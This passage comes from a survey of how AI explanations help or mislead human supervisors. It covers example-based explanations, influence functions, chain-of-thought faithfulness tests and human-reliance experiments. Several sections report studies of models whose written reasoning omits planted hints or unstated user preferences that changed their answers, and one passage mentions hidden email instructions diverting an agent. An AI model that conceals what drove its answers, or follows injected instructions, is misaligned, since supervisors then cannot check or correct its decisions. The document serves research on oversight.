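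The participants were not typical users, since 73% had often used machine-learning tools or considered themselves experts. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than usual. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a test of 274 people, who relied more on wrong recommendations when explanations contained examples, even though these explanations seemed to make the model easier to understand.

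People may also use examples as a shortcut. Casolin and colleagues describe an earlier study of bird identification in which examples that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were particularly misleading. Participants may have decided whether to trust the AI by checking whether the examples agreed with it, instead of comparing the birds.

### How examples persuade wrongly

Selective retrieval is the most serious danger. If 62 of 100 similar applicants repaid, a program can show only those 62, without inventing anything or being designed to deceive. *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2020) defines case-based explanations as prior cases that can provide "compelling support for the system's conclusions". A program built to that definition would not need to show case B. The bank can avoid this by fixing the distance and the number of cases in advance, and always showing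 the nearest ones whatever their outcomes.

A single vivid case can also outweigh better evidence. After reading about one borrower who took the money and disappeared, an officer may refuse the next similar applicant, even though the records of the other 99 are a much better guide to the risk.

Finally, the recorded outcome may be wrong. B might appear as a default because a clerk credited the payments to another account. If 5% of recorded outcomes are wrong, the chance that at least one of two displayed outcomes is wrong is about 10%. A single wrong outcome would change a success rate over 1,000 cases by only 0.1 percentage points.

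### Training examples that shaped the answer

A similar case may have played no part in producing the answer. Removing B from thousands of training records would probably leave the agent's 62% almost unchanged. Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021), in *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*, call this lack of attribution the core problem with example-based methods, although they note that the methods are easy to compute and have done well in user studies. The problem doesn't arise when an agent decides by a vote among the nearest cases, because those cases do produce its answer.

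The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the agent without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a model trained on *n* examples, leaving out example *z* changes the error on the present case by approximately

(1/*n*) × *g*(present)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

The gradient *g* measures how the error on a case responds to small changes in the model's coefficients. The matrix *H* contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which measure how sharply that error rises as the coefficients move away from their fitted values. The term (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*) estimates how the coefficients would change if *z* were removed from the training data, and *g*(present) converts that into a change in error on the present case. A positive result means *z* helped the model with the present case.

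For a model with one coefficient, the estimate can be very close to the result of retraining. Suppose 75 of 100 past applicants repaid and the model gives everyone a 75% chance. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome, *g* for an applicant who defaulted is 0.75 and *H* is 1. The estimated effect of leaving out this applicant is a rise of 0.75 percentage points in the prediction, while retraining would give 75 out of 99, a rise of 0.76 points.

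Influential examples would often surprise a supervisor. Weber and colleagues report criticism that these examples are often outliers and that the sets chosen for different cases overlap substantially. Someone with an income of 90 thousand and four missed payments may have shifted the coefficients more than A did, despite looking nothing like the present applicant. This makes the method better suited to developers searching for faulty training records than to an officer judging one loan.

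The calculation also becomes impractical for large models, because *H* has a row and a column for every coefficient. For a model with 7 billion coefficients, it would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. *TRAK* (2023) applies one to fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that cause a language model to state a fact. Its benchmark uses facts that a model answers correctly only after further training on a set of abstracts. A method is scored on whether it retrieves the abstracts that express the same fact. The test is imperfect because an abstract can express a fact without having taught it to the model.

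### Tracing a language model's words

Another approach gives up on measuring influence and searches for matching text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool for OLMo, a family of language models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. For the largest model they cover, the data comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works as follows:

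1. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a lookup takes about 40 steps instead of a scan of the whole collection.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, judging by how rare their words are. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps at most 23.
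3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and merges duplicates and overlaps.
4. It ranks the documents by how much their wording overlaps with the user's question and the whole answer.

The first three steps took 4.5 seconds on average over 98 conversations. A language model then rated how relevant the documents were, and 63% of those ranked first were on the right topic.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, and it can also help a user check facts. When OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a matching document, find the web page it came from and judge whether to believe that page. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The training data may repeat a false statement many times, and each copy would match.

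*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) shows why a match doesn't identify a cause. In its example, a model writes a biography of the singer Celine Dion, and one of the matching passages is "Born on March 30, 1968, in". Many biographies could contain those words, and the model may have learned the date from all of them or from a page that phrased it differently.

The lack of a match proves even less. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. A search for exact wording also needs the complete training data, which the companies behind most commercial models do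 not publish.

### An agent's earlier attempts

For an agent that carries out tasks, a similar past case would be an earlier attempt at a similar task. Experiments in which supervisors see such attempts are hard to find. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on an agent that operates a computer, but participants saw a record of the current attempt, not of earlier ones. A new design for that record helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Adding records of earlier attempts would give supervisors more to read.

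Developers do retrieve past attempts for the agent's own use. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes attempts that only share words or tools with the new task from those whose procedure transfers to it. For example, two requests to cancel a flight may look almost identical, but if only one ticket is refundable, success with one request is weak evidence that the agent will succeed with the other. The paper's system writes the agent a short note on each retrieved attempt, covering which steps carry over, which details to look up again, when the procedure applies and what to verify. A supervisor could probably use such a note more easily than the full record.

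Even an earlier attempt at the same task can mislead a supervisor. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and failed every time on 28. Its overall success rate of 68% implies that it succeeded in a little over half of its attempts at the other 45. For those 45 tasks, using one attempt to predict the next would be little better than a coin toss, and the supervisor could not tell from one attempt whether a task was among them. Three attempts would help, but on a task where the agent had even odds of success, all three would still have the same result a quarter of the time.

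Supervisors can also study past cases before they start work. MIT News describes a training method from 2022 that pairs cases where a person should rely on the AI with similar cases where they should not. The researchers tested it on questions about written passages. Before seeing the AI's answer, people had to decide whether to let it answer for them. Such pairs could teach a supervisor which kinds of cases an agent gets wrong, if the agent they later supervise still fails on the same kinds.

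## The agent's stated reasons

A logic rationale states why the agent recommended approval, as rules or in words, for example "I recommend approval because the income makes up for the two missed payments". With past cases, influential inputs and decision boundaries, the officer has to infer the reason. The officer can compare a stated reason with the file and the bank's policy. But the comparison reveals something about the agent's decision only if the stated reason is the real one, which depends on where it came from.

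### Rules, imitations and generated words

Cancro and colleagues include three quite different things under logic rationale:

- Some agents can show the rules or the decision tree they ran. These are certain to be the steps that produced the answer, although the rules themselves may be wrong.
- For an agent too complex to read, developers can fit a simpler model that imitates it, such as a short list of rules. The only guarantee is a measured rate of agreement with the agent on test cases.
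- A program can generate a sentence that explains the answer. The sentence has no guarantee at all until someone tests it.

An imitation can match the agent's answer for a different reason. Suppose a program condenses the loan formula into the rule "approve anyone who earns at least 40 thousand and has missed no more than two payments". Both the rule and the formula approve the applicant in the loan example. But the rule ignores years in the job. If the applicant had none instead of three, the score would be −0.1 and the agent would recommend refusal. An officer who read the rule would not learn that years in the job made the difference, even if the rule matched the agent on 95% of the bank's records.

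Showing the actual rules was standard in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hundreds of if-then rules collected from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It started from a question, such as which organism was responsible, searched for rules that could answer it, and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules needed. According to one rule, if the patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, then there was fairly strong evidence that the organism was *Bacteroides*.

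When MYCIN asked where the bacteria had entered, the doctor could type WHY. The program then displayed the rule it was using to identify the organism, along with the conditions it had already established and the one it was still checking. If the doctor typed WHY again, the program displayed the rule that needed the organism's identity. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to it.

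These answers were true because MYCIN displayed the same rules it was running, but they did not show why a rule was right. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug stains developing teeth, but the program did not contain that reason, so a doctor considering an exception could not get it by typing WHY. Similarly, the loan formula gives a complete and true account of the score but doesn't explain why a missed payment should lower it by 0.8.

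### Faithful and plausible reasons

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it sounds convincing. It can be either without the other. For example, the loan agent's formula has no input for home ownership. Suppose the agent comes with a text generator, which writes that the agent recommended approval "because the applicant owns a home". An officer might find this plausible, since homeowners have something to lose by defaulting, but it isn't faithful. If the officer changes the file from "owner" to "tenant", the score stays at 0.5.

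In most tests of faithfulness, the tester changes a factor and compares its effect on the answer with what the explanation said about it. A reason is false if it names a factor that made no difference, and incomplete if it leaves out a factor that did. For example, "because the applicant earns 50 thousand" is a true but incomplete reason for approval, since one more missed payment would have led to refusal at the same income.

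In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) aimed to produce plausible reasons without requiring them to be faithful. They used *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river on floating logs. Sixty people played the game and explained their moves aloud, with a ten-second pause after each move. A neural network like those in translation software learned from more than 2,000 of these explanations to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence. One version received only the 7-by-7 grid of squares around the frog, and another received the whole board.

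The researchers then asked 128 people to watch five moves and rate three reasons for each: one from the network, one chosen at random from the players' explanations, and one that three researchers picked as the best. Participants rated whether each reason looked human, justified the move, helped them understand it and gave them confidence in the frog's abilities. The network's reasons scored well above the random ones but below the hand-picked ones. In a second study with 65 people, 48 said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version.

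These ratings cannot show that the reasons were faithful, because participants saw only the moves and the sentences. Human players had made the moves in the videos, so there was no agent whose decisions the network could have described. The preference for the whole-board version also suggests that people could find false reasons convincing. Ehsan and colleagues had found that a game-playing agent did well when it could see only a small area around the frog. If a whole-board rationale cited a distant log to explain such an agent's move, the reason would be false, but people might trust the agent more because it seemed to plan ahead. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their rationales need not reveal how an agent really decides, which they accepted in return for explanations that are quick to produce and easy to read.

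### Tests of language models' written reasoning

Language models can give reasons before or after an answer. Many first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer because everything the model writes becomes input for the words that follow. An explanation written afterwards cannot affect the answer, although it may draw on internal values left over from producing that answer.

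Many researchers treat the chain of thought as a record of how the model decided. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

To test this assumption, researchers plant a factor that should not matter and check whether the reasoning mentions it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, which changed the models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that the question must therefore affect the answer at least partly by a route other than the written reasoning. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes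 into it. How much this changed the answer varied greatly from task to task.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a supervisor shouldn't take length as a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

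Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints towards the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that consisted of text. Another language model, used as a judge, classified the written reasoning as depending on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. A separate keyword search checked for any mention of the hint in the reasoning and in the final answer. The table shows eight of the models. The judge's figures for the other four were between 56% and 63%.

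| Model | Reasoning relied on hint (judge) | Reasoning mentioned hint (keywords) | Final answer mentioned hint (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 93% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 90% | 1% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 98% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 96% | 73% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 94% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% | 80% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 60% | 30% |

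A supervisor who reads only the final answer usually misses the hint, even when it appears in the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 cases by where the hint appears: only in the reasoning (55.4%), in both the reasoning and the answer (32.4%), or in neither (11.8%). Many commercial models show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out the hint as well.

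The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is almost twice the one from the Anthropic study. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition. The definition matters most for hints that quote a professor's opinion. A method that accepted any mention of the professor counted 97% of these cases as faithful, while the judge, which looked for reliance on the opinion, counted 54%. A model can mention the professor but argue for the professor's answer on other grounds, without ever stating that the opinion determined its choice.

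The rate also varied with the type of hint, from 79% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key down to 36% for hints that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model will be as open about one kind of influence as about another.

### Preferences found in emails and notes

A user's files can influence an agent that reads them, even if nobody meant them as instructions. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The models also received information about the user's leanings, either as a direct summary or as raw material such as emails, notes or browsing history. This information came in the user's message or from a tool.

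The researchers looked at answers that took the user's side and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to fit the answer to the user. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the text showing the user's preference came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. They were generally able to infer it. In a separate reading test, all 11 models tested identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

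A low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the preference. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

unreported use = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those state the decision, unreported use is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Unreported use was higher for tool results than for user messages in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

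Some of these answers might have taken the user's side anyway, since each question had two sides. To reduce this problem, Gema and colleagues counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the information. Between 43% and 58% of answers took the user's side, depending on how the model received the information. The share was lowest for raw material from tools, so part of the gap may exist because such material influenced the models less and left them with less to report.

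Asking for better reasons did not reliably help. When the instructions told the models to name the source of each piece of information and how it shaped the answer, the gap in unreported use between tools and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models used the user's message without reporting it more often than before.

### Whether an omission makes reasoning unfaithful

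Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A model performs a huge number of calculations in parallel, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They took reasoning from three small models that the hint test had labelled unfaithful, and applied two other tests:

- They replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, it had depended on the reasoning.
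- They altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, then asked for the answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changed, what the step expressed had mattered to the model.

The verdicts often differed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half the chains of thought that the researchers could examine with the unlearning test contained a step that mattered. But on the three-dots test, most of this model's reasoning about the professor hint counted as unfaithful. The tests measure different things, so "unfaithful" means little unless the researcher also names the test.

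Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer repeatedly. When Gemma-3-4B answered 16 times with the professor hint, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that a single chain of thought is often merely incomplete. But a 13% chance per attempt would produce that figure if the attempts were independent and equally likely to mention the hint. A supervisor normally reads only one chain of thought, so would usually see no mention. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in the question's metadata or in a pattern of marked answers.

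The distinction matters less for a supervisor than for a theory of explanation. If a loan agent changes its recommendation because of an applicant's name, but explains it truthfully and only partially by citing income and missed payments, the loan officer still lacks the one fact that would justify overriding the recommendation.

### Reasoning that the task requires

Written reasoning may be more informative on harder tasks. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing anything, so it is not surprising when its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. But it may be unable to do a harder task without writing out intermediate steps, and those steps then have to contain information about how it reached its answer.

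METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this argument. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems too hard for them to solve, with clues to the answers. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. For each clue, the researchers estimated how likely the model was to decode it without writing anything, and classed the clue as requiring written reasoning if that chance was 1% or less.

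In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps it took to decode it. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. A model that wrote "in a dream I saw that I should multiply 8 by 2" would pass if it showed the rest of the calculation, even though it lied about where the calculation came from. When METR required the model to say that it was using a clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

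METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning and decide whether the answer came from a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the answers that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. But if only 1% of answers used a clue, about four in five of the answers it flagged would be false positives. The experimental conditions were also favourable in some respects, because unusual prompts made the models use the clues reliably, and the researchers kept only clues that the models could decode.

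The argument therefore supports reading the reasoning for multi-step work, such as a long calculation or a plan to repair software. It helps less with simple influences, which include many of those a supervisor most wants to know about. A model can favour a familiar name or the user's political side without writing out any steps. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that a probe on a model's activations, applied before the model has written any reasoning, predicts its use of a hint just as well as a language model that reads the whole chain of thought does.

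Gema and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers tailored to the user's preferences. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when given both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning added at most 0.02 to the AUROC when the preferences were in the user's message, and nothing detectable when they came from tools.

For some tasks, developers can make the answer depend on the written steps. Young describes a method in which the model translates a question into a program, which a computer runs to get the answer. A supervisor can then read the steps that ran, as with MYCIN, but not how the model arrived at them. If a model writes a loan formula that penalises a certain postcode, the supervisor can see the penalty but not why the model put it there.

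### Explanations and their predictive value

Planted hints become less useful for testing as models get harder to sway. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by testing, as described earlier, how much a model's explanations help observers predict its answers. The share of errors that an explanation removes is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raises an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85% removes a quarter of the observer's errors. The actual rise for the 18 models was between 4 and 11 percentage points. The conclusion was the same when observers read the chain of thought instead of an explanation meant for the user.

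When models predicted incomes, their explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to mislead every observer if the new case differed from the original in education, but no more likely if it differed in sex, race or age. So the misleading explanations did not mainly conceal social bias. Mayne and colleagues think that models have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter most to a task. This is a problem for supervisors, who would rely on explanations most for those factors.

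Better-sounding explanations can also do harm. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain the causes of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak observers predict that behaviour but misled strong ones. The models' accounts of what would change their behaviour were specific but often wrong.

### Reports on internal states and decision weights

A model's explanation of an answer may be partly guesswork based on the question, so researchers have tested whether models can report facts about themselves that they could not infer from the conversation. In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic recorded the pattern of activations that a word produces in a model, added that pattern to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best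 settings. It hardly ever reported a thought when none had been inserted, so a report was good evidence of an inserted thought, but the lack of a report did not show that nothing had been inserted.

Another experiment, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, is closer to what a loan officer needs. They trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans, using randomly chosen weights for the options' features. The training examples contained choices but never stated the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each feature counted, the reported weights had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. The reports therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true weights, which is too little to audit a trade-off such as a loan agent counting one missed payment as much as 16 thousand of income. Training the models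 on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75.

Results from weights or thoughts that researchers have put into a model may not carry over to its ordinary behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues studied three tools that read a model's activations from outside. The tools had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but for naturally occurring behaviour they did not improve predictions of which changes to a prompt would matter. Their outputs usually described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

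### Reasons given before acting

An agent can also give its reasons before it acts. Cancro and colleagues call this proactive timing and cite work by Zhu and Williams on robots that explain their actions in advance. For example, a robot might say it will collect red resources because its partner is low on them, and the partner can then reply that blue ones are more urgent. The partner can judge whether the action makes sense without knowing whether the stated reason is the robot's actual one.

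The plan has to be specific enough for a supervisor to object to. "I will resolve the customer's complaint" leaves almost everything unspecified. "I will check the ticket's refund conditions, then refund £80 to the original card" lets a supervisor question the amount, the card or the order of the steps before the agent issues the refund.

Approving a plan protects the supervisor only if the agent then follows it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that, among other things, updates its plan in response to results, so some departures are normal. If the ticket turns out to be non-refundable, for example, the agent should not issue the refund. But a hidden instruction in an email could also cause a departure, and the supervisor could not foresee it from the approved plan. A program outside the agent can compare each proposed action with the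 plan and pause for new approval if the amount, the recipient or the type of action differs.

This comparison needs only the plan and the actions, which makes it much easier than a test of faithfulness but also means it can't confirm the agent's motive. An agent that refunds exactly £80 has kept to its plan, but it may have chosen the refund because earlier refunds earned high ratings rather than because the customer was entitled to one. To find out, the supervisor would have to remove the record of those ratings and see whether the agent still proposes the refund.

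## Experiments that compare kinds of information

To find out which kind of information helps most, researchers ask several groups of people to make the same decisions and show each group a different message from the agent. The results often seem to conflict, partly because some experiments measure the accuracy of the final decision, while others measure how often people accept the agent's answer, how much they trust it or how fair they think it is.

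### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, most published between 2023 and 2025. In 20 of them, people answered alone before they saw the AI's answer. Without that first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agrees with the AI was persuaded by it or already thought the same. Sixteen of the 22 experiments reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, eight reported underreliance, and eight reported how often people changed their first answer after seeing the AI's.

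These measures can give conflicting results. In the earlier example of a bank whose officer and agent make independent errors, only the agent is right on 261 of the 1,000 applications, only the officer is right on 91, and both are wrong on 39. The table compares three officers who make these same first judgements but respond differently to the agent.

| | Partly recognises the agent's errors | Switches at random | Always follows the agent |
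|---|---|---|---|
| Switched after disagreeing | 241 of 352 | 241 of 352 | 352 of 352 |
| Accepted wrong answers (overreliance) | 80 of 130 | 101 of 130 | 130 of 130 |
| Rejected right answers (underreliance) | 61 of 870 | 82 of 870 | 0 of 870 |
| Final accuracy | 85.9% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

The first two officers switch the same number of times, but the first makes 42 more correct decisions. The most accurate officer always follows the agent and so contributes nothing.

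Raees and Papangelis describe two measures from 2023 that separate these officers better. The first is how often the officer switches when only the agent is right, and the second is how often the officer doesn't switch when only the officer is right. These rates are 77% and 55% for the officer who recognises some errors, 69% and 32% for the one who switches at random, and 100% and 0% for the one who always follows. The two rates add up to about 100% for an officer who switches at random, however often, so a total well above 100% shows that the officer can tell right answers from wrong ones. The measures also leave out the 39 shared mistakes, which the usual count of overreliance includes even though the officer made them before seeing the agent's answer.

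Most experiments also ask people how much they trust the AI or how well they understand it. These ratings can't replace counting how often people decide correctly, since people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that people's ratings did not predict how well they performed on the same tasks.

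In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and confidence at each stage of a decision. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles each, with eight possible answers per puzzle. The students answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the AI's score. They could change their answer after each new piece of information.

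| Stage | Accuracy | Student's confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, though no more confident. Reading the explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When a student had disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the student's accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation. If the researchers had measured only confidence, the explanations would have seemed to help. The study had 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

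### Accuracy gains from accepting more answers

The experiment on deceptive text mentioned earlier comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Each condition had 80 participants from Mechanical Turk, who each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
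| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The answer, with the most influential words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.0% |

Similar cases and influential words both seem to help a good deal, but people who saw the highlighted words gained very little from choosing which answers to accept. They accepted 78.7% of the AI's answers and were right 72.5% of the time. The AI was right 87% of the time, and there were only two possible answers, so rejecting an answer was right whenever the AI was wrong. Someone who accepted 78.7% of the answers at random would therefore have been right 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71% of the time.

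Lai and Tan also tested messages that should not have persuaded anyone. Highlighting random words significantly increased how often people accepted the AI's answers, to 73.4%. People also accepted its answers more often when told that it was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when they were also told that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10.

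*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2021) points out that earlier studies had found gains from explanations only in tasks where the AI alone did better than both the person alone and the best human-AI team. In those tasks, people would have done even better by always accepting the AI's answer.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether the AI gave explanations or stated its confidence made no significant difference to these results.

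*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested whether if-then rules improve people's decisions. In the experiment, 300 people predicted either incomes or reoffending. Some had no help from an AI, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw both the answer and a rule that was enough to produce it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

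On incomes, the AI was right about 84% of the time. People were more accurate with its answers than without them, but adding the rules made no significant further difference. On reoffending, the AI was right 69% of the time and people alone 64%, and neither the answers nor the rules significantly improved people's accuracy. The five-point gap was probably too small for people to gain much by following the AI more often.

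Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's answers were more accurate than the AI. Thirteen of them were predicting reoffending. Ten of those thirteen saw only the answers, and three also saw the rules. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that rules help people catch the AI's mistakes.

### Messages that helped people catch mistakes

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, found a much larger benefit. They recruited 160 people to search buildings in a simulated town with a scout robot, and analysed the 140 with complete data. The robot scanned each building and said whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. A participant who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the simulation and had to restart the mission.

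One version of the robot was always right, and another was wrong in about 17% of its assessments because its faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen. Each version gave its assessment alone, with its confidence, or with a report of what its sensors had detected. The results for the faulty robot were as follows.

| | Assessment only | With confidence | With sensor report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 19 | 18 |
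| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |
| Wrong assessments accepted (estimate) | 57% | 28% | 34% |
| Right assessments rejected (estimate) | 22% | 4% | 9% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. With two options, a decision is correct if the participant accepts a right assessment or rejects a wrong one. The share of correct decisions minus the share that followed the robot therefore equals the share that rejected a wrong assessment minus the share that accepted one. This difference is 7.3 percentage points for people who saw the robot's confidence. Since 16.7% of assessments were wrong, these participants rejected a wrong assessment in 12.0% of decisions and accepted one in 4.7%, which means they accepted 28% of the wrong assessments. These estimates are rough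 because participants who restarted a mission faced a slightly different mix of buildings.

Each message reduced both overreliance and underreliance. With either message, people also made more correct decisions than the robot, which was right about 83% of the time. The messages made no significant difference with the perfect robot, since there were no mistakes to catch.

The robot's confidence helped people more than the model's confidence did in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's census experiment. The census model was more accurate than people even when it was unsure, so rejecting its doubtful answers did not help them. In the robot experiment, the faulty camera caused conflicting sensor readings, so the robot's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong. People also found out inside each building whether the robot had been right. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that people could have learned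 their own rule, such as ignoring the robot when its confidence was below 75%. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment had similar feedback on their icing aid.

The two messages did not differ significantly on any measure, but the sensor reports would be more useful in the long run because they could lead someone to suspect the camera and have it repaired. People who saw only the confidence figure felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, although the figure contained no information about this.

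### Explanations that people can check

In two more experiments, Cohen and colleagues tested which messages help people reject wrong answers and find the right ones. They gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. Another 80 students each got ten questions on logical reasoning about short texts, taken from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The table shows some of the groups, each with 20 students.

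| Task and message | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

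On the puzzles, students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time. Every group with AI support did much better, but the differences between kinds of support were not significant. On the LSAT, the AI's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other message. With them, students scored above the AI's own 60% but still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

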